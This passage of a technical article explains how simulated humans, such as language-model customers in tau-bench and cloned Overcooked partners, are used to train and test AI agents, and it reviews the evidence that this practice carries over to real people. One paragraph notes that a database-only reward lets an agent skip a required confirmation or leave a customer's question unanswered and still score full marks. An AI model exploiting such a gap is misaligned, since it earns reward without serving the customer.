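# Simulated humans as stand-ins for real people in AI training

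## What is a simulated human, and why train an AI with one?

A simulated human is a program that takes a person's place while developers train or test an AI system, called the agent. It may be a small neural network that copies how people moved their characters in a video game, or a large language model instructed to behave like a customer or a survey respondent. The agent practises with the simulated human and afterwards works with real people. How useful this practice is depends on how closely the simulated human resembles real people, and on which of its errors matter.

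In *MUA-RL*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained language models as customer-service agents for an imaginary shop and an imaginary airline, with OpenAI's GPT-4o playing every customer. The tasks came from *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark for such agents. Each task includes an instruction that only the simulated customer receives. In one, the customer is Mei Davis, who wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If the shop allows only the return or the exchange, she will take whichever saves more money, but she wants to hear both amounts. The instruction also describes her as "in debt and sad today, but very brief". The agent has only the shop's rules, a set of database tools and whatever the customer types, so it has to ask her for the rest.

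The model playing the customer ends the conversation by writing a stop marker. A program then compares the shop's database with the one correct final state and gives the agent a 1 if they match or a 0 if they don't.

That number is the *reward*, and the conversation from greeting to stop marker is an *episode*. The agent's *policy* is how it chooses what to do next. For a language model, the policy is the probability it gives to each possible message or tool call, given everything so far. *Reinforcement learning* improves the policy by trial and error. The agent plays through many episodes without being shown a model answer, and the training algorithm makes the choices that led to high reward more likely. Zhao and colleagues had the agent attempt each task eight times, compared the eight rewards, and shifted the policy towards the better attempts. With 165 tasks and 25 passes through them,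 that comes to about 33,000 conversations of up to 30 turns each.

### Why not practise with real people?

A company could in principle hire people for 33,000 conversations, but that figure covers only one training run, and Zhao and colleagues trained models of three sizes. Games need far more practice. In *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) used a simplified version of the video game *Overcooked*, in which two cooks share a kitchen. They recorded about 18,000 timesteps of people playing together in each kitchen. In four of the five kitchens, the agent had already trained for 3 to 7 million timesteps by the time it was playing only with the simulated person. Even 3 million timesteps is more than 160 times the recorded human play. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) notes that reinforcement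 learning can need many trial interactions, each of which requires a user to take part.

A recording of a customer-service call shows how the customer replied to what the agent said, but not how they would have replied to a better question. To address this, *Neural User Simulation for Corpus-based Policy Optimisation for Spoken Dialogue Systems* (2018) proposes training a simulator on the fixed recordings, so that the agent can try strategies that do not appear in them. However, the simulator has little evidence of how people respond to those strategies.

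Developers also want to repeat an experiment exactly, which they can't do with real people. Someone who has already returned a water bottle can't come to the same conversation fresh. Yao and colleagues measured reliability by running the same task several times with the same simulated customer. GPT-4o, as the agent, solved about 61% of the shop tasks on a single attempt, but its chance of solving a task on all eight attempts was only about 25%. A developer who tried each task once would have missed this inconsistency, and finding eight interchangeable people to play the same customer would be impractical.

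Training with real people can also harm them, because early in training an agent will make mistakes such as cancelling the wrong order or rebooking a passenger onto the wrong flight. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (Suh, Raj and colleagues, 2026) lists avoiding this risk as an advantage of simulation, along with scale and cost. Of the three, only this one would still matter to a developer with unlimited money, who could pay for the conversations but would still be exposing people to a system that does not yet work.

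### The person as part of the environment

In reinforcement learning, the *environment* is everything the agent acts on but does not fully control. For the customer-service agent, that means the database, the shop's rules and the customer. After each action, a transition function determines the environment's next state. The same database call on the same records always has the same result, but the result of a message to the customer depends on how the customer reacts. In τ-bench, the language model simulating the customer draws its reply at random from many possible ones, so the same question can lead to different conversations.

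Suh and colleagues describe the user as the environment's transition function. Carroll and colleagues built this idea into their code by placing a cloned partner, a simulated human that learned to copy recorded play, inside the game and treating its moves as part of the game's dynamics. The training algorithm therefore treated a game for two cooks as a game for one, with the second cook as part of the kitchen. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Agent-World Gap*, a survey of models that predict how text environments change, likewise treat a user's reply as a next state to predict, as they do web pages and terminal outputs.

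So a developer who swaps the customer for a language model has changed the task, much as a change in gravity would change the task for a walking robot. The mathematics makes this plain. In the notation of Phan, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *MIMESIS*, lightly simplified, training maximises

$$J(\text{agent};\,\text{simulator}) = \mathbb{E}_{c}\;\mathbb{E}_{e \sim P(\cdot \mid c,\ \text{agent},\ \text{simulator})}\big[R(c,e)\big].$$

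Here $c$ is a task from the training set, $e$ is an episode that results when this agent and this simulator work through the task, $R$ is the reward, and the two $\mathbb{E}$ signs take the average over tasks and over episodes. The simulator stays frozen while the algorithm adjusts the agent. What the developer wants is a high value of

$$J(\text{agent};\,\text{people}),$$

which is the same expression with real people producing the other half of each episode. The training algorithm never computes this second quantity. It climbs the first one, and the developer hopes that the second rises too.

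*Transfer* is the part of an agent's improvement with the simulator that carries over to real people. Suppose, with invented numbers, that training raises the agent's success rate from 50% to 80% with the simulator and from 45% to 54% with people. Then 9 of the 30 points it gained in practice carried over. Transfer can also be zero, or negative if the agent picks up habits that people find worse than what it did before.

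### Distribution shift and the sim-to-real gap

The two objectives diverge because of *distribution shift*, a difference between the mix of situations a learned system encounters in training and the mix it encounters in use. With simulated humans, this shift happens twice.

Language models instructed to play a user tend to write predictable replies. Suh and colleagues describe this as making the transition function, which is how the conversation changes in response to the agent, nearly deterministic. Real people rephrase things confusingly, skip steps and get annoyed, so an agent that has practised only with predictable simulated users may have learned to handle only a narrow range of the conversations it will face.

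The simulated human also faces a distribution shift. A cloned partner learns from recordings of people playing with people, then spends millions of timesteps playing with an agent whose habits no person had. Reinforcement learning keeps changing those habits, so the agent can reach the positions where the clone has the least data and plays least like a human. Carroll and colleagues expected reinforcement learning to exploit such errors, a problem discussed in a section below. They proposed, among other fixes, periodically having people play with the current agent and retraining the clone on the resulting data.

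This problem is usually called the *sim-to-real gap*, a term from robotics, which has faced it for longer. In *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2025) distinguish two gaps. The *reality gap* is the difference between the simulated environment and the real one, such as slightly inaccurate friction or a battery that never runs down. The *performance gap* is the difference between a policy $\pi$'s scores in the two environments, $|J_{\text{sim}}(\pi) - J_{\text{real}}(\pi)|$. The performance gap can be large for simulated customers. Phan and colleagues tested the same agent, built on OpenAI's GPT-5.5, on τ-bench tasks with real and simulated customers. It succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with real people, compared with 82.4% to 84.4% when leading commercial language models played the customer.

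A gap of about 20 points makes the simulated score unreliable as a forecast, but the gap alone doesn't determine how much an agent would learn from simulated customers. If they were easier than people by the same amount for every agent, every improvement made with them would carry over in full. Training suffers when the simulator is easier in a particular way, such as by volunteering facts that people leave out, because the agent then has no reason to learn to ask for them.

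Results in robotics give some grounds for optimism. Aljalbout and colleagues note that a simulator need not match reality exactly, since a policy can be robust to the differences, and training in simulation played a key part in drones that outraced human champions. However, they list people among the weak spots of robot simulators, which usually replace them with simplified figures that follow preset paths and have a few basic reactions. An engineer who doubts a simulator's friction can measure the real floor, but nobody has a comparable short list of quantities to measure in a customer.

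### Partner, speaker, judge

Simulated humans do three different jobs, and a mistake has different consequences in each.

As a *partner*, the simulated human acts alongside the agent, as the second cook does in *Overcooked*. An error in the simulation gives the agent a wrong expectation about what the other player will do. Carroll and colleagues use two tiny game trees to explain why overestimating the human hurts the agent in cooperation but not in competition. In the competitive tree, the agent plans for the worst and expects 3 points, but gets 7 when the human makes a mistake. In the cooperative tree, the agent expects the human to pick the best branch and aims for 8 points, but both players get 1 when the human makes a mistake.

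As a *speaker*, the simulated human writes the user's side of a conversation, and so controls what the agent finds out and when. If a simulated Mei Davis listed every wish and every fallback in her first message, the agent would get no practice at drawing out what a terse, unhappy customer wants, even if the reward were perfectly accurate and the agent earned it honestly.

As a *judge*, the simulated human decides whether the work was good, and its errors go directly into $R$. A poor judge therefore trains the agent to do the wrong thing, and more training makes this worse, whereas a poor speaker leaves the agent short of practice. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026) point out in *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* that a simulated user may sound natural yet approve broken work or overlook an important requirement.

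Some designs separate speaking as the user from judging the agent. In Suh and colleagues' experiments, one language model speaks as the user, and two others score the finished conversation from 0 to 10. The scoring models are given the user's underlying aim, which the agent never sees. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) adds a survey after each τ-bench conversation, in which human or simulated users rate the agent, so that their ratings can be compared separately from their messages. The two jobs sometimes overlap, as when a simulated customer ends the conversation because it has judged that nothing more needs doing.

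Zhao and colleagues avoided a simulated judge by checking the database, which a charming message cannot change. This removes one source of error, but others remain. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that an agent could break the shop's policy by processing a return without asking the customer to confirm it, and still earn full reward. Their original check required the agent to tell Mei Davis the two amounts she asked about. Zhao and colleagues dropped that requirement because they found that it interfered with learning to use the tools, so under their version an agent could leave her question unanswered and still score 1.

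### From rules to language models

The practice is older than language models. *Neural User Simulation* traces the first statistical user simulator to 1997. It was a table of probabilities for the user's next move given the system's last one, with no goal and no memory of earlier turns, so the simulated caller wandered incoherently. The most prominent design of the following decade, which Jost Schatzmann and colleagues at Cambridge published in 2007, used an agenda. *Neural Approaches to Conversational AI* (2018) describes how the program draws a random goal, hides it from the dialogue system, and keeps a stack of things still to do, which it updates after every turn. Such a simulator stays on topic, but according to *A Survey on Recent Advances and Challenges in Reinforcement Learning Methods* (2022), its rules take experts a lot of work to write, and more as the task becomes more complex.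 Around 2016 researchers began to train neural networks that learned the user's behaviour entirely from recorded dialogues. Carroll and colleagues introduced cloned partners to *Overcooked* in 2019. By 2024 a paragraph of plain English about Mei Davis could replace the hand-written rules, and a year later Zhao and colleagues were using simulated customers of that kind for reinforcement learning.

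Researchers were slower to test the results with real people. In 2005, Schatzmann, Stuttle and colleagues noted in *Effects of the User Model on Simulation-Based Learning of Dialogue Strategies* that, after a decade of work, strategies learned from simulated users had seldom been tested in trials with real ones. In 2026, Suh and colleagues trained assistants that differed only in the simulator used, then tested them with 283 people.

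## Does practising with a cloned partner help an agent play with real people?

Carroll and colleagues introduced cloned partners in 2019 and tested the resulting agents with real people, which dialogue researchers had mostly not done. When paired with people, agents that had practised with a clone scored higher than agents that had practised with copies of themselves. The advantage was smaller than in simulation, and later work gives reason to doubt that it came only from the clone's resemblance to people.

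### Why a teammate's mistake differs from an opponent's

By 2019, programs trained by self-play, in which an agent trains with copies of itself, had performed impressively against human experts at Go, Dota and StarCraft, even though they met no people in training. Carroll and colleagues suspected that the programs could handle human opponents because the games were competitive.

The two small game trees described above show why. When the human makes a mistake, the competitive agent gets a higher payoff than it planned for, while the cooperative agent gets a lower one.

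The same reasoning holds for larger games. Write $u(a,h)$ for the agent's payoff when it plays $a$ and the human replies with $h$. A competitive agent assumes the worst reply, so it picks the move $a^*$ with the highest value of $\min_h u(a,h)$. Whatever the human then does,

$$u(a^*,h)\;\ge\;\min_{h'}u(a^*,h').$$

The agent's forecast is therefore a floor. An agent that assumes a perfect teammate picks the move with the highest value of $\max_h u(a,h)$ instead, and the inequality turns round:

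$$u(a^*,h)\;\le\;\max_{h'}u(a^*,h').$$

Now the forecast is a ceiling, and the assumption gives no protection against a result far below it.

Even a teammate who makes no mistakes can be a problem, because agents that train together can settle on private conventions. Carroll and colleagues give an example from *Hanabi*, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards but their own and rely on hints. Agents that had trained together used the hint "red" or "yellow" to mean that the newest card was playable, which no human partner would immediately understand.

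### How to clone a cook

In the simplified *Overcooked*, two cooks work on a grid. At each timestep, a cook can move in one of four directions, wait, or interact with whatever is in front of them. The cooks put three onions in a pot, wait 20 timesteps for the soup to cook, put it in a dish and carry it to the serving area. Each delivery earns the pair 20 points, and a test game lasts 400 timesteps.

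Carroll and colleagues designed most of their five kitchens to make coordination hard in a particular way. Cramped Room is so small that the cooks easily collide. In Asymmetric Advantages, one cook is better placed to fill the pots and the other to deliver the soup. Coordination Ring is a loop that both cooks must travel around without blocking each other. In Forced Coordination, neither cook can serve a soup alone, so they have to hand things over. In Counter Circuit, passing onions across the central counter works better than carrying them around it, but this strategy is easy to miss.

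Behaviour cloning treats human play as a classification problem, in which a model predicts which of the six actions a person took in a given situation. Carroll and colleagues recruited pairs of players online and recorded games of about 1,200 timesteps. They discarded games that ended early or in which the pair scored less than roughly what one person could manage alone (220 points in Cramped Room, for instance). That left 12 to 17 games per kitchen. They then split each game into one recording per player, which doubled the number of examples to about 36,000 per kitchen.

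This is very little data for a neural network, so they did part of the work by hand. Instead of the raw grid, the clone receives 64 numbers that describe the situation. These include the positions, relative to each player, of the other cook, the nearest onion, dish and soup, and the nearest pot at each stage of filling. The network has two layers of 64 units and outputs a probability for each action. Training adjusts its weights $\theta$ to minimise the *cross-entropy loss*,

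$$L(\theta)=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log \pi_\theta\big(a_i\mid\phi(s_i)\big),$$

where $N$ is the number of recorded moves, $\phi(s_i)$ is the 64-number description of situation $i$, and $a_i$ is what the person did. If the network gave the person's actual move a probability of 0.5, that move adds 0.69 to the sum. If it gave the move a probability of 0.01, the move adds 4.6. The loss therefore punishes confident wrong predictions heavily. It contains no term for soup: the clone learns to do what people did, whether or not it was a good idea.

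The finished clones sometimes got stuck, for instance when two of them kept walking into each other. Carroll and colleagues added a rule that makes a clone take a random action once it has been stuck in the same position for three timesteps.

Carroll and colleagues also made two clones for each kitchen, from separate halves of the games. The agent trained with one and was tested with the other, which stood in for an unfamiliar person. Had they tested it with its training partner, a high score might have meant only that it had learned that clone's quirks. The test is still an easy one, because both clones have the same features and network design and learned from the same pool of recruits, so they probably differ from real people in similar ways. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that the training clone is very likely more similar to the test clone than to a real person.

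### Results with the test clone

The agent trained with the clone used reinforcement learning to find a *best response*, the policy that scores highest with that fixed partner. In most kitchens, agents that began with a competent clone never learned to cook well and relied on the clone to earn points. The agent therefore trained first with a copy of itself (self-play), and the clone gradually replaced the copy. Self-play was unnecessary only in Forced Coordination, where the agent earns nothing unless it does its share.

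Carroll and colleagues compared this agent with three others. The first trained only through self-play. The second came from population-based training, in which three agents practise with one another and altered copies of the best periodically replace the worst. The third was the training clone itself, which had learned only by imitation.

The self-play and population agents did very well when paired with agents like themselves, but they struggled when paired with the test clone to match even an agent trained only by imitation. The agent trained with a clone did better than both.

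To see how much room for improvement remained, Carroll and colleagues trained one more agent directly with the test clone. Its score, which they called the "gold standard" and drew as a dotted line on their charts, estimates what the same training method could achieve with a perfect model of the partner. The gap between this score and that of the agent trained with the other clone is the score lost by modelling the wrong person. The gold standard is lower than what self-play agents score with each other, because even an ideal teammate cannot fully make up for a partner who plays like a human.

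### Results with 60 people

Carroll and colleagues then recruited 60 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each person played in all five kitchens with only one of three agents: self-play, population-based or clone-trained. The clone-trained agent did better than both others in three kitchens and about as well as the better of them in the remaining two. Across all kitchens, its lead was statistically significant over self-play (p = .01) and over population-based training (p < .01). In some kitchens, a person paired with this agent outscored two people playing together.

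That result depends partly on which games are included. Carroll and colleagues removed 41 games, some because the recording was broken and others because the person made little attempt to cook and mostly watched the agent or got in its way. When the uncooperative games were included, the lead over population-based training held, but the lead over self-play fell just short of significance (p = .06). Excluding them is defensible, since someone who isn't trying to cook reveals little about teamwork. But some real users also test a new system to see where it breaks, and the clones hadn't learned from anyone like them.

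The advantage was smallest where the clone was poor. In the first three kitchens, most clones paired with themselves scored about as well as an average person, but in Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit they scored much lower. Carroll and colleagues blame the clones for the agent's weaker results with people in those two kitchens. In one of the two starting positions in Asymmetric Advantages, the clone was good, but the reinforcement learning went badly and the agent left most of the hard work to its partner.

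The lead was also smaller with people than with the test clone, probably because people adapt. In Cramped Room, the self-play agent kept trying to take one route to the serving area even when a person stood in the way. People worked this out and moved, which the test clone could not do. Such adjustments help the most rigid agents most, so they narrow the gap. The agent trained with a clone also never had the chance to learn how people change in response to it.

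Still, watching the games gives some idea of how the practice helped. In Asymmetric Advantages, the self-play agent used only the top pot and would wait there while the person was busy filling the bottom one. The clone-trained agent used both. In Coordination Ring, the self-play and population agents usually played as if traffic would flow in one direction, and kept colliding with people until they gave way. The clone-trained agent tended to adapt to the person's route when carrying onions.

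### A wrong model can be worse than none

Carroll and colleagues ran a parallel experiment with planners, which search ahead for a good sequence of moves. Planning took so much computation that they could test only two kitchens. One planner, which had no model of human behaviour, worked out the best plan for both cooks, made its own first move, and replanned after seeing what its partner did. It scored well with a copy of itself and badly with the test clone, largely because it planned for a partner that moved optimally. A planner with an exact copy of the test clone did better. But a planner that used the training clone as its model could do much worse than the one with no human model.

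This happened because the planner and its partner got stuck in loops. For example, the two cooks might meet in a narrow passage, where the planner's model predicts that the partner will step aside. The planner waits, but the real partner stays put. Nothing in the kitchen has changed, so the planner makes the same prediction and waits again, often until the game is over. To reduce the computation needed for the search, Carroll and colleagues had made every program always choose its most probable action, so no random move could break the deadlock.

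The planner therefore had trouble because it treated a wrong prediction as certain. Practising with a clone whose moves were partly random probably protected the reinforcement learning agents from this. Adding a rough human model to a system can make it perform worse than it would without one.

### What the clones get wrong

The rule that frees stuck clones doesn't fix the compounding errors that cause them to get stuck. One odd move takes a clone slightly outside the situations it learned from, where its next move is more likely to be odd.

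In *Evaluating the Robustness of Collaborative Agents* (2021), Knott, Carroll and colleagues measured how badly clones cope with unusual situations. They borrowed the unit test, which programmers use to check a program on specific tricky inputs. Each test puts a player in a situation where the right action is obvious to a person, such as a finished soup on a counter or a partner who has stopped moving. They built the tests for four new kitchens and ran each test 50 times.

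The clones passed 21% of the tests about unusual kitchen states, 45% of those about unusual partners, and 29% of those that also required remembering what the partner had been doing. For comparison, Knott and colleagues wrote a human model by hand that lists the tasks that need doing, picks one and plans a route, with deliberate pauses and errors to make it play more like a person. It passed 81%, 74% and 53% of the same three groups of tests. Yet in ordinary games the clones averaged 71.8 points and the hand-written model 77.7, so a developer who looked only at average scores would have seen little difference.

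The sturdier model was generally not the better practice partner. Agents trained with one hand-written partner handled unusual kitchen states better than agents trained with one clone, but did no better, and sometimes worse, on the other measures. That benefit largely disappeared when training games began from situations taken from recordings of people. Training with 20 clones, which differed only in their random starting weights, beat training with one clone on both the tests and average reward. No trained agent passed more than 65% of the tests. Knott and colleagues did not confirm these rankings with people, because human play in early trials varied too much to give a clear signal without a huge sample.

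Clones also reproduce only some of the ways people play. Yu, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased*, compared Carroll and colleagues' clones with the original recordings in three kitchens. For each game, they calculated the share of onions a player put in the pots and the share of soups that player delivered. The clones' shares fell within a narrow part of the human range.

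This is probably due in large part to the clones learning from many people's pooled moves and seeing only the present state of the kitchen. If half the players always deliver the soup and the other half never do, a clone without memory will deliver it about half the time, so the agent never practises with either kind of person. Training one clone per person might help, but Knott and colleagues could not collect enough play from each individual. Cloning averages skill in a similar way. According to *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (2022), a clone of a mixed group often gets a middling score, which makes it hard for an agent to learn how to support stronger players.

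A narrow clone is a poor partner for testing agents as well as a limited one for training them. In Counter Circuit, Yu and colleagues' agent scored about 107 points with the clone, slightly below the 109 to 111 of the strongest rival method. With real people it scored more than 155, against about 135 for the same rival. Yu and colleagues slowed their agents to human speed for the games with people, so the size of the scores can't be compared between the two tests. The rankings can be, and testing with the clone failed to show the agent's lead with real people, which was about one soup per game.

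### Did the clone help because it resembled people?

A clone behaves more erratically than a self-play agent, so its partner encounters a wider variety of situations. Carroll and colleagues thought it unlikely that this variety, rather than the clone's resemblance to people, explained their result. Population-based training should also have produced more robust agents, yet it did no better than self-play, and planners can handle any situation but still did badly with the test clone. They conceded, though, that training on a wide enough range of situations might recover most of the lost performance.

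In *OvercookedV2* (2025), Gessler, Ellis and colleagues found strong support for the rival explanation. They first played with the agents that Carroll and colleagues had released online, including the clone-trained one. Even in Cramped Room, the simplest kitchen, a person could make the agents fail by leaving plates on several counters. The agents could still have made soup, but they stood in corners or kept picking up and putting down the same onion.

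Gessler and colleagues then trained ten self-play agents separately and paired them with one another, so that each met partners it had never trained with. To widen the agents' experience, they had every pair play together, saved every tenth situation, and let each agent start its training games from these situations. They repeated this ten times during training. Each agent still trained only with itself, so it had no chance to learn another agent's conventions. The table gives the average scores.

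| Kitchen | Ordinary self-play, with itself | Ordinary self-play, with strangers | Varied starts, with strangers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 259 | 257 | 255 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 278 | 278 | 276 |
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 198 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 193 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 140 |

In the three kitchens where agents had scored worse with unfamiliar partners, training from varied starting states recovered most of the lost points without any human data. Gessler and colleagues concluded that agents fail in *Overcooked* mainly because they meet unfamiliar situations, and that the game is therefore a poor test of coordination.

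This weakens the case that the agents trained with a clone did well in 2019 because the clone resembled people, but it doesn't settle the matter. The strangers in the table are other programs, trained by the same method. People may have habits that no self-play agent has, and the 2019 agents that practised with a clone did play better with people than the population-based ones. A cleaner experiment would train one agent with a clone and another with a partner that is just as erratic but unlike a person, then pair both with people.

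A practice partner's resemblance to real people probably matters more in games where the players know different things. Gessler and colleagues built new kitchens in which only one cook can see the recipe and must convey it to the other. In one of these, agents trained from varied starting states scored 156 when paired with themselves and −17 with strangers, because each pair had invented its own signals. Practising with a partner that signals as people do might help an agent read a stranger's signals, but familiarity with many kitchen states does not.

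### How researchers use clones now

The 2019 recipe has lasted, with repairs. *Optimal Behavior Prior* (2022) keeps its two steps, a human model and then a best response to it, and tries to make do with less human data. More data alone does not cure the weakness in unfamiliar situations. For *Hanabi*, Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025), in *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, had 101,096 recorded two-player games, and still judged that cloning alone would not carry over well to situations absent from the recordings. They therefore trained a clone and then improved it by self-play, while penalising it for drifting away from human habits. Training minimises

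$$(1-\lambda)\,L_{\text{game}}+\lambda\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_{\text{clone}}\,\|\,\pi_{\text{new}}\big).$$

$L_{\text{game}}$ is the usual reinforcement-learning loss, which falls as play improves. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, measures how far the new policy's action probabilities have moved from the clone's. The weight $\lambda$ lies between 0 and 1. At 0 the program is trained only to score points, and at 1 it is trained only to copy the clone. In between, it can learn sensible moves for situations the recordings never covered while keeping human conventions elsewhere. Dizdarević and colleagues tested the trained program by pairing it with the original clones, having it predict moves in unseen human games, and comparing its style of play with the recordings. These checks all rely on recordings or other programs, so they can't show how it would respond to a live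 player who does something new.

Many researchers use clones only to evaluate agents. In *Mastering Zero-Shot Interactions in Cooperative and Competitive Simultaneous Games*, Mahlau, Schubert and Rosenhahn (2024) reported a 37.6% improvement over the previous best *Overcooked* method, with a clone as the only stand-in for human players. Given what Yu and colleagues found, that figure is weak evidence of how well the method would work with people.

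Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, count more than 700 papers that use *Overcooked* to study coordination with unfamiliar partners. They tested their own agent with clones in the five original kitchens and with 73 people in Coordination Ring and Counter Circuit. It came first in both tests, whereas in Yu and colleagues' Counter Circuit games the agent that did best with clones did not do best with people.

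## Which ways of building game partners have worked best with real players?

No method has won every comparison, and in most studies with people, the authors' own method came first. Studies have repeatedly found that practice partners need to differ in skill as well as in habits. The one *Overcooked* study that used a small number of human recordings to adjust a varied population of programs got its best scores that way. Researchers still disagree about how much those recordings add, partly because they often train rival methods with less data or computing power than the original authors used.

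### A population that never saw a person

Carroll and colleagues' best agent practised with one model of a person. *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* (Strouse, McKee and colleagues, 2021) introduced a two-stage method, *Fictitious Co-Play*, which uses no recordings of people and instead has the agent practise with 96 programs.

1. Train 32 agents by self-play, each starting from a different random network. Keep three versions of each: untrained, about half as good as it will become, and fully trained.
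2. Freeze all 96 versions. Train a new agent with them, drawing a partner at random for each game.

The agents from the 32 training runs learn different conventions, such as which way to step when two cooks meet head-on. The saved versions add differences in skill without extra training, since every agent passes through lower skill levels as it learns. The partners don't change while the new agent trains, so it has to adapt to them.

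The agent and a test clone together delivered 10.6 soups a game when the agent had also practised with weaker versions of its training partners, but only 4.7 when it had practised only with fully trained ones. The number of self-play runs mattered less. Deliveries were 8.4 with 4 runs, 10.6 with 32 and 10.8 with 128.

Strouse and colleagues then recruited 114 people through the online recruitment service Prolific. Each person played 20 one-minute games across the five kitchens and, after every two games, said which of the last two partners they preferred. The study compared the full Fictitious Co-Play agent with four others: a self-play agent, an agent from a population of 32 that had trained together, a clone-trained agent, and a Fictitious Co-Play agent that had practised only with fully trained partners. Averaged over the kitchens, people delivered more soups with the full Fictitious Co-Play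 agent than with any other (p < .001 in each comparison). They also preferred it to each of the others, though the preference over the clone-trained agent was only just statistically significant (p = .047).

Practising with 32 experts and no weaker partners was probably worse than practising with a single clone. The comparison with the version that lacked weaker partners gave a larger test statistic (t = 14.4) than the comparison with the clone-trained agent (t = 7.8), even though it used fewer games.

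Weak partners may help because people stand still for much of a game, and Fictitious Co-Play agents encounter this in training while self-play agents rarely do. The Fictitious Co-Play agent also divided its work between two cooking pots slightly more evenly than people do, while the other agents strongly favoured one pot. It learned this human-like habit without any human data, presumably because an agent that sticks to one pot does badly with varied partners.

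### Sampling partners from a learned space

A pool of 96 partners still holds only 96 ways to play. Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents*, tried to fill in the gaps between them. Their method, GAMMA, learns a model of how partners vary and then draws new partners from it. (These sampled partners are the "generative agents" of the title.)

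The model is a *variational autoencoder*, which has two parts. An encoder reads the record of a game, $\tau$, and summarises the player's style in a code $z$ of 16 numbers. A decoder takes that code and what the player has seen and done so far, and predicts the next action. Training adjusts both parts to minimise

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathbb{E}_{\tau}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{z\sim q(z\mid\tau)}\Big[-\sum_{t}\log p(a_t\mid z,\tau_{<t})\Big]+\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(z\mid\tau)\,\|\,\mathcal{N}(0,I)\big)\Big].$$

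Here $q$ is the encoder, $p$ is the decoder, $a_t$ is the player's action at time $t$, and $\tau_{<t}$ is everything before it. The first term is the behaviour cloning loss, except that the decoder also receives the code as input. This addresses the averaging problem in ordinary clones, because the code can record what kind of player this is.

The second term keeps the codes close to a standard bell-shaped distribution, written $\mathcal{N}(0,I)$, and $\beta$ sets how strongly. A randomly drawn code should then produce a plausible player whose style blends those in the records. Without this term, the encoder could give every recorded game its own isolated code, and a code drawn from the gaps between them might produce nonsensical play. For each practice game, GAMMA draws a new code, and the decoder uses it to play the partner.

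The records can come from people or programs. Liang and colleagues also tried a mixture, which they called human-adaptive sampling. They trained the autoencoder on games between programs, adjusted it with a few human games, and drew codes near the average code of the human players.

They tested nine agents with 80 people in one-minute games. The games used two kitchens, Counter Circuit and a new version called Multi-strategy Counter, in which the cooks can make onion or tomato soup and the wrong ingredient can ruin a pot. Three of the agents, Fictitious Co-Play, MEP and CoMeDi, practised directly with a population of programs. MEP rewards the population for varied behaviour, while CoMeDi trains partners to do badly with one another so that they adopt incompatible conventions. The table gives average scores with people.

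| What the agent practised with | Counter Circuit | Multi-strategy Counter |
|---|---|---|
| Fictitious Co-Play population | 26.2 | 34.4 |
| GAMMA model of that population | 57.9 | 65.4 |
| CoMeDi population | 56.9 | 27.1 |
| GAMMA model of that population | 72.2 | 34.7 |
| MEP population | 76.2 | 64.0 |
| GAMMA model of that population | 81.1 | 88.3 |
| Clone of human players | 53.5 | 85.3 |
| GAMMA model of human players | 59.7 | 77.5 |
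| GAMMA model of MEP population, adjusted with human games | 91.1 | 93.1 |

Replacing a set of partners with a GAMMA model trained on the same data raised the score in seven of eight comparisons, and six of those gains were statistically significant. The score did not rise for the model trained only on human games in Multi-strategy Counter, where Liang and colleagues had just 38 recordings.

GAMMA also can't produce a strategy that is missing from its data. The CoMeDi population contained no tomato cooks, because a tomato cook and an onion cook can ruin each other's soup and CoMeDi avoids partners that sabotage the game. The agent that practised with GAMMA's model of this population never learned to use tomatoes.

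### Are recordings of people worth collecting?

Strouse and colleagues concluded that an agent could do better with people if it had never trained on human data, but Liang and colleagues' results suggest the opposite. In Counter Circuit, their agent trained with clones of human players scored about twice as much as Fictitious Co-Play. In Multi-strategy Counter, it scored two and a half times as much and also beat the agents trained with the other two populations.

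One difference between the studies was their clones. Strouse and colleagues recorded five games per kitchen and used half of that data for the practice clone. Carroll and colleagues had earlier recorded 12 to 17 games per kitchen, which produced better clones in Counter Circuit and Forced Coordination. Liang and colleagues used those older recordings for Counter Circuit.

Their version of Fictitious Co-Play was also smaller than the original, with 8 self-play runs instead of 32 and 100 million timesteps of training for the final agent instead of a billion. The smaller population is probably not the whole explanation, since Strouse and colleagues' agent made only 14% fewer deliveries with a test clone when they cut the runs from 32 to 8. The two groups also used different networks and training algorithms and gave their agents different views of the kitchen, and nobody has separated the effects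 of these choices.

The results also depend on which kitchens were tested. Liang and colleagues tested only the two they considered most complex, while Strouse and colleagues averaged over five. A second recipe gives players more ways to work together, so a population of programs can miss more of what people do. That could explain why using human data worked so well in Multi-strategy Counter, but not the reversal in Counter Circuit, where Strouse and colleagues found Fictitious Co-Play at least as good as its rivals.

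Two rows of the table share the same population, so comparing them gives a fairer estimate of what recordings add. Adjusting GAMMA's model of the MEP population with human games raised the score by 10 points in Counter Circuit and by about 5 in Multi-strategy Counter. The first gain equals half a soup per game, and the second is about as large as its margin of error. Recordings therefore seem to help, but by much less than the comparison between clones and Fictitious Co-Play suggests. The combined method's lead over the plain clone-trained agent was also statistically significant only in Counter Circuit (p = .43 in Multi-strategy Counter).

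### Staying close to human habits

Where recordings are plentiful, researchers can use them to restrain the agent as well as to build its partners. For the card game *Hanabi*, *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (2022) draws on about 240,000 two-player games from the website BoardGameArena. Its method, piKL3, builds on an earlier rule called piKL, which chooses an action $a$ with probability

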